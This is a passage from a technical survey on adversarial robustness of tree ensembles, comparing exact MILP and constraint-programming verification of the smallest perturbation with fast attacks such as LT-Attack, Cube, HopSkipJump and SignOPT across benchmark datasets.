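In the 2025 study, Gerlach and colleagues found that two kinds of robustly trained forest took about as long to verify as ordinary ones. They checked all models at the same radius, whereas a search for r* has to reach a larger radius when the model is more robust. They also found no correlation between a model's training time and its verification time.

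The way a model is made robust can affect exact solving time more than its size does. The model that Kantchelian and colleagues hardened in 2016 and the robust model that Chen's team published in 2019 both separate 2s from 6s using 1,000 trees of depth 6. Gurobi was still searching after a day on a six-core machine for the 2016 model, but took between 92 and 177 seconds on average for the 2019 model, depending on the study. Newer software and more processor threads must explain part of the difference, but they probably don't explain all of a factor of about 500 or more.

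The two models differ mainly in their training. The 2016 team added more than 11 million modified images, each with up to 28 changed pixels, over 1,000 rounds of boosting. It is an open question why this produced such a hard model. To get any result for it, the team gave Gurobi a starting solution from a fast attack and kept the best solution it had found after an hour.

### How weak the relaxation is on trained models

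In the worked example, the LP relaxation gave a lower bound of 1.19 when r* was 4, or 30% of the true value. Chen and colleagues measured the same gap on their nine models:

| Dataset | Standard: bound / r* | Share | Robust: bound / r* | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.064 / 0.210 | 30% | 0.078 / 0.400 | 20% |
| diabetes | 0.015 / 0.049 | 31% | 0.035 / 0.112 | 31% |
| ijcnn1 | 0.008 / 0.030 | 27% | 0.009 / 0.036 | 25% |
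| webspam | 0.0002 / 0.00076 | 26% | 0.0024 / 0.015 | 16% |
| covtype | 0.005 / 0.028 | 18% | 0.0053 / 0.046 | 12% |
| HIGGS | 0.00035 / 0.0028 | 13% | 0.00031 / 0.0084 | 4% |
| MNIST | 0.003 / 0.011 | 27% | 0.019 / 0.264 | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.003 / 0.014 | 21% | 0.009 / 0.091 | 10% |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 0.016 / 0.057 | 28% | 0.039 / 0.313 | 12% |

Models that take longer to solve tend to have weaker bounds. Among the robust models, the five slowest are the five with bounds of 12% or less. This is expected from branch and bound, but it is only a correlation across nine models, and HIGGS is an exception. Its robust model has a much weaker bound than its standard model, but the solver finished slightly sooner on the robust one.

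The relaxation is the easy version of the problem, yet it took about 40% to 90% as long as the full MILP. On the standard HIGGS model, the relaxation took 50 minutes and the full MILP took 68.

These figures suggest that a very large number of branches was not the main reason for the long times. Linear programs with tens of thousands of variables and constraints can be slow to solve even once. The hardened model of 2016 is a better example than HIGGS of the number of branches growing out of control. The difference between the two times isn't necessarily the time spent on branching, because a MILP solver can use the whole-number requirement to simplify the program before solving any relaxation.

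### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

The timings for the nine models are from 2019 and 2020, and both solvers and encodings have changed since. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four exact approaches to finding the closest input with a desired label, on ten datasets and three types of ensemble. One was a MILP solved with Gurobi 12. Two translated the problem into logic, one for the SMT solver Z3 and one for a maximum-satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver, which satisfies all the compulsory clauses at the lowest total penalty for breaking optional ones. The fourth was the paper's own method, a constraint program solved with Google's CP-SAT.

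The constraint program has one whole-number variable per numerical feature, which indicates the interval containing the feature's value. In the worked example, two such variables, one each for x1 and x2, replace the MILP's four test variables. Each has three possible values. After each choice, the solver deletes values that have become impossible. If it chooses the +2 leaf in tree A, x2 must be at most 3, which leaves only the −2 leaf in tree B and rules out the +4 leaf in tree C. A positive total then needs C's +1 leaf, so x1 must exceed 6. This one choice leads to the closest adversarial example, at distance 4, but the solver must still rule out closer ones through A's other leaves.

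The constraint program performed best overall, but no approach was best in every case. MaxSAT did particularly well on moderate-sized forests in which every tree casts one equal vote. The MILP remained competitive when trees contribute scores and each feature has a moderate number of distinct thresholds, especially when counting only the solver's time, not the time to build the program. So the number of thresholds per feature affects which solver is best, and a slow result from one solver doesn't show that the model itself is hard.

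MILP solvers now also handle larger ensembles on a related problem, the search for glitches. Chandra and colleagues report that most of their searches finished within about an hour and a half, for models with up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 and hundreds of features. Such a model can have 255,000 tests, more than three times as many as the HIGGS model. But a search can stop at the first glitch, and they found glitches in almost every model they examined. A solver can't stop early in this way when it has to prove that no closer adversarial example exists.

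None of these newer studies repeats the search for r* on the nine models, so they don't show how long HIGGS would take today. Gerlach and colleagues show that exact verification can be practical on a single core for tuned models of moderate size. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On each dataset, the slowest kind of model to verify took about 100 times as long as the fastest. For the two robust forests that were quickest to train, verification still took 10 to 100 times as long as training. That time adds up when a developer verifies every candidate model while tuning, as this team did, so they verified only a small sample of inputs for each candidate.

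## How do fast attacks search for a small perturbation?

A fast attack searches only a small part of the input space and returns the best adversarial example it finds there. Some attacks start at the original input and change it until the label flips. Others start from an input that already has the other label and pull it closer. Some attacks require access to the trees themselves, while others use the model's score or only its label.

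### Changing one feature at a time

Besides their MILP, Kantchelian and colleagues published a greedy attack called coordinate descent for the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed features. If the input has a negative score, the attack considers every value of every feature at each step and makes the single change that raises the score most. It stops once the label flips.

From (2, 2) in the worked example, changing x1 alone can raise the score to at most +1, while changing x2 alone can raise it to +4. The attack therefore moves x2 past 9 and stops after one step. This is optimal in ℓ0, because at least one feature must change. But the rule ignores how far a feature moves, and this adversarial example is at ℓ∞ distance 7, whereas r* is 4.

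On a stump ensemble, the greedy rule always finds the ℓ0 optimum, because each feature's contribution is independent of the others. In deeper trees, two features may help only when both change, and the attack may start with a third feature that looks better alone. The published loop also stops only when the label flips, so it would run forever on an ensemble that gives every input the same label, such as the one built from the unsatisfiable formula. It can also cycle, because when every single change lowers the score, the attack makes the least harmful one and may undo it in the next step.

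Finding the best single change is the slowest step. The score changes only at thresholds, so a model with |f| tests has about |f| values to try. Brute force runs each value through all |T| trees, which takes O(|f| |T| log(|f|/|T|)) time if the trees are balanced.

Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with symbolic prediction. It walks down each tree once and keeps track of which feature would have to change to reach the current node, and to what range of values. If a node needs changes to two features, the walk abandons that branch. For (2, 2) it produces four entries:

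| Tree | Leaf reached | Feature changed | New value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | x1 | above 4 | +4 |
| B | +2 | x2 | above 3 | +4 |
| C | +1 | x1 | above 6 | +2 |
| C | +4 | x2 | above 9 | +5 |

The −1 leaves of A and B are missing because reaching them requires changing both features. The entries for each feature add up to a gain of 6 for raising x1 above 6 and a gain of 9 for raising x2 above 9, so the attack picks x2.

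The walk and the final sorting take O(|f| log |f|) time. This running time and that of brute force are both polynomial, so Kantchelian and colleagues are wrong to call the method "an exponential improvement over the brute force method". The saving is roughly a factor of the number of trees, reduced somewhat by the ratio of the logarithms. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, brute force needs about 60 million operations per step and symbolic prediction about 200,000, ignoring constant factors. This nearly 300-fold saving was enough to let the team generate new adversarial examples in every round of boosting.

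The two searches that Zaro ran on network traffic are also coordinate searches, but they work at a fixed ℓ∞ radius. They set each feature to the best value they find before moving to the next. The tree-aware search tries values on both sides of each threshold, or of 24 randomly chosen thresholds if more than 24 fall within a feature's range. With 42 changeable features and three passes, it tries up to 6,300 values per input, compared with 168 for two passes of the simpler search.

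After each change, Zaro repairs the input so that it could describe real traffic. It clips values to the range seen in training, rounds whole-number features, and puts the minimum, mean and maximum of each quantity back in order.

With at most 24 thresholds in range, the tree-aware search finds the best value of one feature exactly, but the result can still depend on the order of the features. For example, suppose the input is (2, 2) and the radius is 5, which is large enough for an attack to exist. If the search visits x1 first, it moves x1 past 6 and succeeds. If it visits x2 first, it moves x2 past 3, because that raises the score from −5 to −1. After that, changing either feature alone within the radius cannot raise the score above −1. Succeeding would require raising x1 and lowering x2 together, which a search that changes one feature at a time and keeps only improvements never does,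 however many passes it makes.

### Changing one leaf at a time

LT-Attack, by Zhang and colleagues, searches among leaf tuples instead of inputs. It starts from an adversarial example and moves toward the original input x while keeping the label flipped. It therefore has an upper bound on r* from the start, and each step tightens the bound.

Two valid leaf tuples are neighbours if they differ in exactly one tree. LT-Attack repeats the following steps:

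1. Take the common box of the current leaf tuple and find its closest point to x.
2. List the neighbouring tuples that could be closer.
3. Discard those with the original label.
4. Move to the closest remaining tuple if it is closer than the current one. Otherwise stop.

The second step is faster than trying every leaf of every tree because it only needs to consider changes to some of the trees. Let x′ be the closest point from the first step. If x′ differs from x in some feature, it lies on a wall of the common box, and that wall belongs to at least one tree's leaf box. Moving closer to x in that feature crosses the wall and so puts the point in a different leaf of that tree. Zhang and colleagues call the trees whose leaf boxes have x′ on their edge the bound trees, and prove that every neighbour closer to x has a different leaf in at least one of them.

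For each bound tree, the attack sets that tree's leaf aside and intersects the boxes of the other K − 1 leaves. It then walks down the tree and collects the other leaves whose boxes overlap this intersection. Each of them gives a valid tuple, because axis-aligned boxes that overlap in pairs share a common point. The attack updates the score using only the difference between the two leaves' values, without running the model again.

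The intersection of hundreds of boxes is usually small, so few of the tree's thresholds cut through it and few leaves qualify. On the MNIST model, which has 400 trees of depth 8 and up to 102,400 leaves in total, the attack examined an average of about 368 neighbours per step and stopped after about 159 steps. On the HIGGS model, which has 300 trees, the averages were 24 neighbours per step and 107 steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one step takes about as much computation as one run of the model.

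Under ℓ∞, the attack can't take more steps than the model has thresholds, ignoring moves that only break ties. This is because every possible distance is the gap between a feature's value and one of its thresholds, and each step has to lower the distance.

NaiveFeature and NaiveLeaf search simpler neighbourhoods than LT-Attack. NaiveFeature moves x′ just past one wall of its cell, which is fast but gets stuck early because reaching a given leaf often requires changing several features. NaiveLeaf moves x′ to the closest point in any other leaf of any tree and runs the whole model to find the resulting tuple. On MNIST, NaiveFeature reached an average ℓ2 distance of 0.229 in 0.07 seconds, NaiveLeaf reached 0.081 in 2.4 seconds, and LT-Attack reached 0.108 in 0.1 seconds. LT-Attack was therefore about 24 times faster than NaiveLeaf, but its perturbations were about a third larger.

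### Getting stuck

In the worked example, LT-Attack can start in any of the three positive cells. This is what it does in ℓ∞, allowing only one tree to change at a time:

| Starting cell | Closest point to (2, 2) | Bound trees | Closer neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 4, x2 > 9 (score +4) | just past (2, 9) | C | C to its −1 leaf: score −1 | stops at 7 |
| 4 < x1 ≤ 6, x2 > 9 (score +2) | just past (4, 9) | A, B, C | C to its +1 leaf: score −1; C to its −1 leaf: score −3 | stops at 7 |
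| x1 > 6, x2 ≤ 3 (score +1) | just past (6, 2) | C | C to its −1 leaf: score −1 | stops at 4 |

Only the search from the last start finds r*. From the first cell, moving closer would require leaving tree C's +4 leaf, and the score without that leaf is negative. The optimal tuple is A's +2 leaf, B's −2 leaf and C's +1 leaf. It differs from the starting tuple in all three trees, and no single-leaf change toward it yields an adversarial example. NaiveLeaf would also stop at 7 here.

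LT-Attack stops when every neighbour of the current tuple that is closer to x has the original label. Zhang and colleagues prove that no valid combination of the leaves appearing in these neighbours is a closer adversarial example, even if it changes many trees at once.

To see why, suppose such a combination existed, and compare it with the final tuple tree by tree. If one of its leaf changes moves the score further to the flipped side or leaves it unchanged, making only that change keeps the label flipped. If every change moves the score back toward the original label, one change alone moves it back less than all of them together. Since the label stays flipped with all of them, it also stays flipped with just one. In both cases a single change gives a closer adversarial example, so the attack would not have stopped.

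The theorem does not cover any leaf that becomes available only after another tree has changed. In the first row of the table, the only closer neighbour contains A's −2 leaf, B's +2 leaf and C's −1 leaf. They form one combination, with a score of −1, so the theorem excludes very little. None of these three leaves belongs to the optimal tuple.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much the distance found can exceed r*. If tree C's threshold on x2 were 900 instead of 9, the search from the first start would stop at distance 898, while r* would still be 4. This is expected because a fast attack with a guaranteed approximation factor would imply P = NP.

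On trained models, LT-Attack can stop many trees away from the optimum. Zhang and colleagues compared its stopping point with the optimum on the HIGGS model, which has 300 trees, and found that a median of 23 leaves differed. They then estimated how many leaves the attack would have to change in a single step to continue to the optimum. The median was 8 and the maximum 121. These estimates come from a greedy procedure that looks for some path with falling distances, which LT-Attack would not necessarily follow. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 8 trees out of 300, which is too many to try them all.

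### Restarts, shared thresholds and noise

The main remedy is to run the search from several starting points. To find each one, the implementation adds Gaussian noise to x, redrawing the noise until the label flips, and then uses a binary search along the line back to x to bring the point closer. LT-Attack then searches from that point. The implementation repeats this process 20 times and keeps the smallest perturbation it finds.

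In the worked example, if the noise is large compared with the thresholds, about half of the starts land in the bottom right cell and half above x2 = 9. The chance that all 20 starts miss the better region is about one in a million. Restarts help much less when few starts lead to the best region. If only 1% do, all 20 miss it 82% of the time.

Shared thresholds need separate treatment. LT-Attack's theory assumes that all thresholds are different, so that crossing one changes a single tree. Real ensembles often repeat thresholds, especially on image data, where a pixel has only 256 possible values. Trees A and B both test x1 ≤ 4, so from the middle cell of the top row the attack can't lower x1 past 4 by changing one tree, because that tree's new leaf would require x1 ≤ 4 while the other tree's leaf still requires x1 > 4.

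The implementation therefore lets several trees change in one step if the same threshold causes all the changes. In ℓ1, the attack can then move from the middle cell to the top left one, which lowers the distance from 9 to 7, but it still doesn't reach 4.

In ℓ∞ and ℓ1, many neighbours are equally far from x, so the implementation breaks ties by choosing the one with the smallest ℓ2 distance. To save time, it first checks the feature that has moved farthest from its original value and skips the others if that one yields an improvement.

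When no neighbour is closer, the implementation changes each feature with probability 0.1 to a random nearby value, and continues the search if one of 300 such trials gives a better adversarial example. This can get the search past a small obstacle, but it wouldn't be enough at (2, 9) in the worked example, where escaping means raising x1 by more than 4 and lowering x2 by at least 6 in the same trial. Only about 3 of the 300 trials would change both features, and the changes would be too small.

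### Random changes and training examples

The Cube attack by Andriushchenko and Hein needs the model's score but not its trees. It fixes an ℓ∞ radius ε and starts at the input x. In each step, every feature has a 25% chance of moving up by 2ε, a 25% chance of moving down by 2ε and a 50% chance of staying put. The attack then moves any feature outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge of that range. It keeps the new input only if the score has moved toward the other label, and it stops after a set number of steps.

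Cube changes many features at once, so it can escape the trap that stops the coordinate search. Suppose that, at radius 5, it has moved x2 from 2 to 7 and is stuck at a score of −1. In the next step, it raises x1 to 7 with probability 1/4 and lowers x2 to −3 with probability 1/4. The label flips if both changes happen, which has probability 1/16, so ten steps would succeed about half the time. With hundreds of features, however, a random step is very unlikely to make one particular combination of changes.

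Under this rule a feature can only have its original value or one of the two ends of its range. In the example, Cube at radius 5 would never try an x1 between 4 and 6. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that for small radii a region with the other label is unlikely to cross the interior of the permitted box and miss all its corners. They cite their upper and lower bounds on robust error, which are close, and for many models equal. This is good evidence for the models and radii they tested, but it doesn't rule out such regions in other ensembles. Because the radius is fixed, estimating r* also takes several runs.

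Rajhans and Khawarev ran Square Attack, a broadly similar random search, on their phishing model. They also used it to generate training examples for tree ensembles.

RBA-Appr, the approximate version of the exact algorithm by Yang and colleagues, cuts down the search by visiting only regions that contain training examples. It needs no starting point and makes a single pass over the relevant training examples.

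If the training data for the worked example included positive examples at (1, 11) and (9, 1), this attack would check the top left and bottom right cells and return 4. Without the second example, it would return 7. It can therefore miss the region closest to x if no training example falls there. This is likely with many features, because there are far more regions than training examples. Entering a training image's region can also require changing hundreds of pixels, and the ℓ∞ distance is almost 1 if even one pixel has to go from black to nearly white. The running time grows with the training set and reached 55 seconds per input for HIGGS, which has 10.5 million training examples.

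### Attacks that see only the label

SignOPT and HopSkipJump work without access to the trees or the score, so an attacker can use them against an online service that returns only "accept" or "reject". Both start from an adversarial example, find the decision boundary between it and x by binary search, and then follow the boundary to points closer to x. They stop when they run out of queries or steps.

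SignOPT searches over directions from x. In each direction, the label flips at some distance from x, and the attack changes the direction slightly to see whether this distance falls. HopSkipJump samples random points around its current boundary point and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, SignOPT used 200 queries per step and HopSkipJump used between 100 and 632.

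These attacks can make progress on tree ensembles where gradient estimates fail, because the score is constant inside a cell but the distance to a wall varies smoothly with direction. From (2, 2), the direction (4, −1) meets the wall at x1 = 6 after an ℓ2 distance of about 4.1. Turning the direction to (1, 0) reduces this distance to 4.

Sampling around a boundary point works poorly when the attack needs information about more than the nearest wall. Near a point on the wall x1 = 6, small changes to x2 don't affect the label, so the samples show only that x1 matters. They miss the nearest wall in another feature if it lies beyond the sampled points. An attack on an image model may use hundreds of queries to learn about a few pixels, whereas LT-Attack reads the thresholds directly from the trees.

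A search that follows the boundary can also get stuck before it finds a smaller perturbation. In the worked example, a search that starts straight up meets the boundary at distance 7. It would have to turn right to find the better answer, but the label never flips in any direction between about 14 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, and small turns can't cross this gap. Turning left also leads to directions with no adversarial examples.

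Even inside a single connected region, the boundary of a tree ensemble has steps. Zhang and colleagues draw an example in which the route along the boundary to a closer point first leads away from x. An attack that accepts only shorter distances can't follow that route. LT-Attack can move directly from one step to the other by changing one leaf, because it doesn't require the two tuples' boxes to touch.

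Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, adapt the label-only approach to data with both numerical and categorical features. Their attack first ranks the features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. It then tries random changes, mostly to the highest-ranked features, over a growing radius until the label changes. The search doesn't use gradients, so flat regions lengthen it but don't stop it. For categorical features, the attack switches between permitted values.

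The attack then uses bisection to locate the boundary between the last input with the original label and the first with a different label. (The text describes a bisection in the space of SHAP values, but the pseudocode interpolates between the two inputs.) Finally, the attack moves features back toward their original values, starting with the one that contributes most to the distance, and undoes any move that restores the original label.

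Suppose the expansion phase finds (1, 12) in the worked example. The bisection stops near (1.3, 9), and the last phase returns x1 to 2 but can't lower x2 further. The final distance is 7, the same as LT-Attack reaches from that region. The last phase only moves features back toward their original values, so it can't raise x1 past 6. The first adversarial example therefore largely determines the result. Kazoom and colleagues claim only that the result is locally minimal under these moves.

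Their distance also differs from the four norms. It weights each squared change by the size of the feature's SHAP value, so changing an influential feature adds more to the distance, although the attack tends to change those features. A feature with a SHAP value of zero could change by any amount without adding to the distance. The distance that the attack minimizes is therefore not directly comparable with r*, and anyone who wants an upper bound on r* has to remeasure the final perturbation in the chosen norm.

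The attack needs SHAP values as well as labels, although Kazoom and colleagues describe it as needing only labels. Computing SHAP values normally requires the model's scores or its trees. An attacker with only labels could estimate them using many extra queries, but the published query count for the search doesn't include these. It includes about log(1/τ) queries for bisection to a precision of τ, and at most a fixed number per feature for the final phase.

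## How close do fast attacks come to the smallest perturbation?

Dividing the size of the perturbation an attack finds by r*, the smallest possible size, measures the attack's accuracy. A ratio of 1 means the attack found the smallest perturbation, and 2 means it found one twice as large. The calculation needs r*, so it is possible only for models on which an exact solver can finish.

Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for LT-Attack, their search that changes one leaf at a time. They attacked Chen and colleagues' nine released boosted models, the robust versions of those models, and nine random forests. They used 500 test inputs for each standard boosted model, 5,000 for each robust one (or the whole test set if it was smaller), and 100 for each forest. The ℓ1 runs used 50 inputs. Every method ran on 20 threads, and LT-Attack used its usual 20 starting points.

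The table gives LT-Attack's average distance divided by the average r*, with the datasets in order of their number of features:

| Dataset | Features | Boosted, ℓ∞ | Boosted, ℓ2 | Boosted, ℓ1 | Robust, ℓ∞ | Robust, ℓ2 | Forest, ℓ∞ | Forest, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 8 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| breast-cancer | 10 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
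| ijcnn1 | 22 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| covtype | 54 | 1.14 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| webspam | 254 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 1.49 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| MNIST | 784 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
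| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

LT-Attack took between 0.001 and 0.37 seconds per input on the standard boosted models in ℓ∞. The largest saving was on HIGGS, where it took 0.036 seconds and the MILP took 52 minutes. The MILP is faster on forests, so LT-Attack saves less time there. On the forest that separates 2s from 6s, the MILP took 0.07 seconds per input in ℓ2 and LT-Attack took 0.045.

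### Where the gap is widest

The ratio is highest on the standard boosted models of images, which have 784 features. It never exceeds 1.23 on the five models with 54 features or fewer. The number of features matters more here than the difficulty of the exact problem. The MILP takes longest on HIGGS, but LT-Attack comes close to r* on that model. The MILP takes only 29 seconds on the model for 2s and 6s, where LT-Attack's perturbations are about 50% larger than r*.

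On the three image models, the ratio is also higher in ℓ∞ than in ℓ1 or ℓ2. A likely reason is that LT-Attack can lower the ℓ∞ distance only after it has reduced the change in every pixel tied for the largest change, one step at a time, while keeping the input misclassified.

In ℓ∞, the difference between LT-Attack's average distance and the smallest perturbation, r*, is slightly larger on robustly trained models than on standard ones, even though the ratio is lower. On MNIST, the attack's average distance is 0.029 and r* is 0.014 for the standard model, compared with 0.290 and 0.270 for the robust model. The difference rises from 0.015 to 0.020, but the ratio falls from 2.07 to 1.07 because r* is 19 times as large. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference rises from 0.015 to 0.019 and the ratio falls from 2.15 to 1.25.

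In ℓ1, robust training has the opposite effect on MNIST, raising the ratio from 1.65 to 2.33, higher than any in the table. Chen and colleagues trained this model to resist ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, so an attacker probably has to move most of the useful pixels by about that much. Picking the wrong pixels then adds little to the ℓ∞ distance, but each unnecessary pixel adds roughly 0.3 to the ℓ1 distance. The averages are consistent with this explanation, since r* is 1.72, or about six changes of 0.3, and LT-Attack's distance is about 4.0, or about thirteen such changes.

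The highest ℓ∞ ratio for a robust model is 1.43, on a tenth dataset, which contains measurements from a Bosch production line. Zhang and colleagues did not attack a standard model for that dataset, so the effect of robust training on the ratio is unknown there.

### The ranking of attacks

The next table compares LT-Attack with the four other attacks on standard boosted models in ℓ∞. Each cell gives the ratio to r* and the time per input.

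| Attack | breast-cancer | covtype | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LT-Attack | 1.06, 0.001 s | 1.14, 0.04 s | 2.07, 0.24 s | 2.15, 0.37 s |
| Cube | 2.39, 0.23 s | 1.29, 0.96 s | 4.00, 4.4 s | 2.92, 5.5 s |
| HopSkipJump | 1.15, 0.07 s | 2.64, 0.21 s | 8.36, 28.7 s | 5.00, 1.8 s |
| SignOPT | 1.16, 0.31 s | 1.68, 0.51 s | 13.93, 3.7 s | 11.9, 4.4 s |
| RBA-Appr | 1.11, 0.0008 s | 3.07, 3.1 s | 70, 4.1 s | 47, 5.6 s |

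LT-Attack found the smallest average perturbation in 54 of the 56 combinations of model and norm in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. This count includes the forests, where Cube was the only other attack compared. Of the two exceptions, LT-Attack tied with Cube on the Fashion-MNIST forest in ℓ∞, and SignOPT had a smaller average on the robust breast-cancer model (0.403 versus 0.404).

The ranking of the other attacks depends on the dataset. Cube came second on seven of the nine standard models in ℓ∞ but worst on breast-cancer, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can be unreliable on such datasets. HopSkipJump beat SignOPT on the image models but did worse on webspam, covtype and HIGGS. RBA-Appr, which searches only regions that contain training examples, is very fast on small datasets but nearly useless on images. Its average ℓ∞ distance on MNIST was 0.983, where the pixel range allows at most 1.

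On the robust models, Cube came much closer to matching LT-Attack. On robust MNIST, its ratio was 1.10, compared with 1.07 for LT-Attack, but Cube took 17 times as long.

SignOPT and HopSkipJump use only the model's predicted labels, while LT-Attack uses the trees themselves. In the main comparison, these two attacks also had one starting point each, while LT-Attack and Cube had 20. The label-only attacks' poor results on images show how much it helps an attacker to know the trees' thresholds. An outsider who can only query the model can't use LT-Attack, but a developer testing a model has the trees and so has little reason to use a label-only attack.

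Cube is at a disadvantage in ℓ1 and ℓ2 because it searches only for ℓ∞ perturbations. Zhang and colleagues took the examples it found for ℓ∞ and measured them in the other norms, and *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) does the same for ℓ2. On Fashion-MNIST, Cube's ratio was 2.92 in ℓ∞ and 4.59 in ℓ2, and the ℓ2 ratio is partly due to this mismatch.

Differences in programming language explain little of the gap in running time. On Fashion-MNIST, SignOPT, HopSkipJump and Cube spent 73%, 57% and 73% of their time inside XGBoost's compiled code. Even if the rest of each program took no time, SignOPT would need 3.2 seconds, HopSkipJump about 1 second and Cube 4 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for LT-Attack.

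The 28.7-second running time for HopSkipJump on MNIST is less reliable. The paper's introduction gives 1.8 seconds for the same run, and the attack took 1.7 seconds on the robust MNIST model. According to a note to the table, the attack's running time fluctuates. The usual time is probably closer to 2 seconds.

### What more starting points and noise buy

Zhang and colleagues also ran LT-Attack, Cube, SignOPT and HopSkipJump with 1 to 40 starting points each, on 50 inputs and with two threads. More starting points tended to give smaller perturbations, but running time grew in proportion. LT-Attack needed only a few starting points to find small perturbations and could be orders of magnitude faster than the other attacks, so its advantage does not depend on having had 20 starting points when some other attacks had one.

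If 1% of starting points lead to the best region, going from 20 starts to 40 lowers the chance of missing it only from 82% to 67%. But LT-Attack could run from about 49,000 starting points in the 15 minutes that the MILP needs for one Fashion-MNIST input. The experiments use far fewer, so they don't show whether more starting points would eliminate the remaining factor of two.

The random noise that LT-Attack adds when it gets stuck has a measurable effect, because Zhang and colleagues switched it off in one of their ℓ2 experiments:

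| Model | Ratio without noise | Ratio with noise | Time without noise | Time with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.105 s | 0.243 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.0 | 1.49 | 0.224 s | 0.400 s |
| HIGGS | 1.3 | 1.14 | 0.031 s | 0.037 s |

On the image models, adding noise roughly doubles LT-Attack's running time and removes about half of the excess distance. LT-Attack then finds smaller perturbations than NaiveLeaf, which considers every leaf of every tree. On MNIST, LT-Attack's average distance falls to 0.072, compared with 0.081 for NaiveLeaf, and it is still about ten times as fast.

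### What the averages hide

All these ratios divide one average by another, so they can be close to 1 even when an attack is far off on some inputs. Suppose r* is 0.1 for one input and 0.001 for another, and an attack returns 0.1 and 0.01. The ratio of the averages is 0.055/0.0505, or about 1.09, although the attack's result for the second input is ten times too large. Inputs far from the boundary dominate both averages, so errors on the inputs that are easiest to attack have little effect on the ratio.

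Zhang and colleagues also counted the trees in which LT-Attack's final leaf tuple differs from the MILP's, which gives some evidence about individual inputs. In this run, again without noise, they found no differences for any input on the breast-cancer model, and none for at least half of the inputs on the diabetes model. The median difference was above zero on all seven larger models. For example, it was 3 trees out of 60 on ijcnn1, 33 out of 400 on MNIST and 172 out of 1,000 on the model for 2s and 6s. A different tuple need not be much farther away, and in ℓ∞ it can be at exactly the same distance. But these counts show that a ratio near 1 does not mean that the attack usually finds the optimum.

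The attack and the MILP did not always run on the same number of inputs. For standard MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, covtype and HIGGS in ℓ∞, the average r* comes from 50 inputs and the attack's average from 500. This affects both ratios above 2. The average r* can vary between samples. For the robust ijcnn1 model, it was 0.022 over 1,000 inputs in one run and 0.036 over 500 in another.

Dividing LT-Attack's averages by the r* values that Chen and colleagues measured on the same models a year earlier changes the ratio from 2.07 to 2.6 on MNIST, from 2.15 to 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 1.00 to 1.4 on HIGGS. The finding that LT-Attack does worst on images does not depend on the small sample, because the ℓ2 ratios of 1.67 and 1.49 come from 500 inputs for both methods.

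Rounding adds further uncertainty when distances are tiny. The ratio of 1.00 for HIGGS is 0.004 divided by 0.004, and because each number has only one significant digit, the true ratio of the averages could be as high as about 1.3. The ratio of 1.25 for webspam is 0.001 divided by 0.0008 and could be as high as 2. The attack on HIGGS is probably not exactly optimal in ℓ∞, since its ratios in ℓ2 and ℓ1 are 1.14 and 1.23.

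Zhang and colleagues designed LT-Attack, chose the settings for the attacks they compared it with, and ran them all. Their code is public, and LT-Attack's lead on large models is too wide for small changes in settings to reverse, but an independent replication would be more convincing.

### Later comparisons

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, by a different team, reports exact distances for ten datasets, some of which also appear above. Its models are much smaller, and the boosted ones have 50 trees with a depth of at most 6. At that size the MILP took between 0.05 and 1.3 seconds per input, so an approximate attack saves little time unless there are many inputs.

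The paper speeds up the MILP by fixing most of the features. It first attacks a few hundred inputs to see which features the solver changes most often. It then allows changes only to those features, usually 5% to 40% of the total, and deletes every branch that has become unreachable. This made the MILP 2.4 to 6.6 times as fast on the boosted models, but it also made the average perturbation 1.3 to 3.8 times as large as r*, with the worst result again on MNIST (0.030 against 0.008). These averages exclude the 2% to 10% of inputs for which the restricted search found no adversarial example within the permitted radius although one existed.

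When the restricted search fails, the solver can search all the features. This combination finds an adversarial example within the radius whenever the full search does, so it gives the correct robust accuracy. But the distances it returns on MNIST are still 3.6 times too large on average. Whether an attack is accurate enough therefore depends on whether a user wants the robust accuracy or the size of the smallest perturbation.

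The second attack in the paper is Veritas, from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020). It looks for the highest score within a fixed ℓ∞ radius by building a leaf tuple one tree at a time, always extending the most promising partial tuple. On the boosted models it was 12 to about 160 times as fast as the MILP. Its adversarial examples on MNIST had an average distance of 0.291, or 36 times r*. This distance doesn't measure the quality of the search, because Veritas used nearly all of the permitted radius of 0.3 to make the wrong prediction as confident as possible.

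Veritas can search for the smallest perturbation by binary search over the radius. Devos and colleagues ran this search 1,260 times on an MNIST model with trees of depth 5, each time for a randomly chosen wrong label, and allowed 10 seconds for each of the ten steps. In 99% of the runs, Veritas found an adversarial example and proved that none existed at a smaller whole-number pixel distance, so the ratio was exactly 1. LT-Attack's ratio of 2.07 comes from a much larger MNIST model, with 400 trees of depth 8, so the two results don't show which method is better. Neither paper compares them on the same model.

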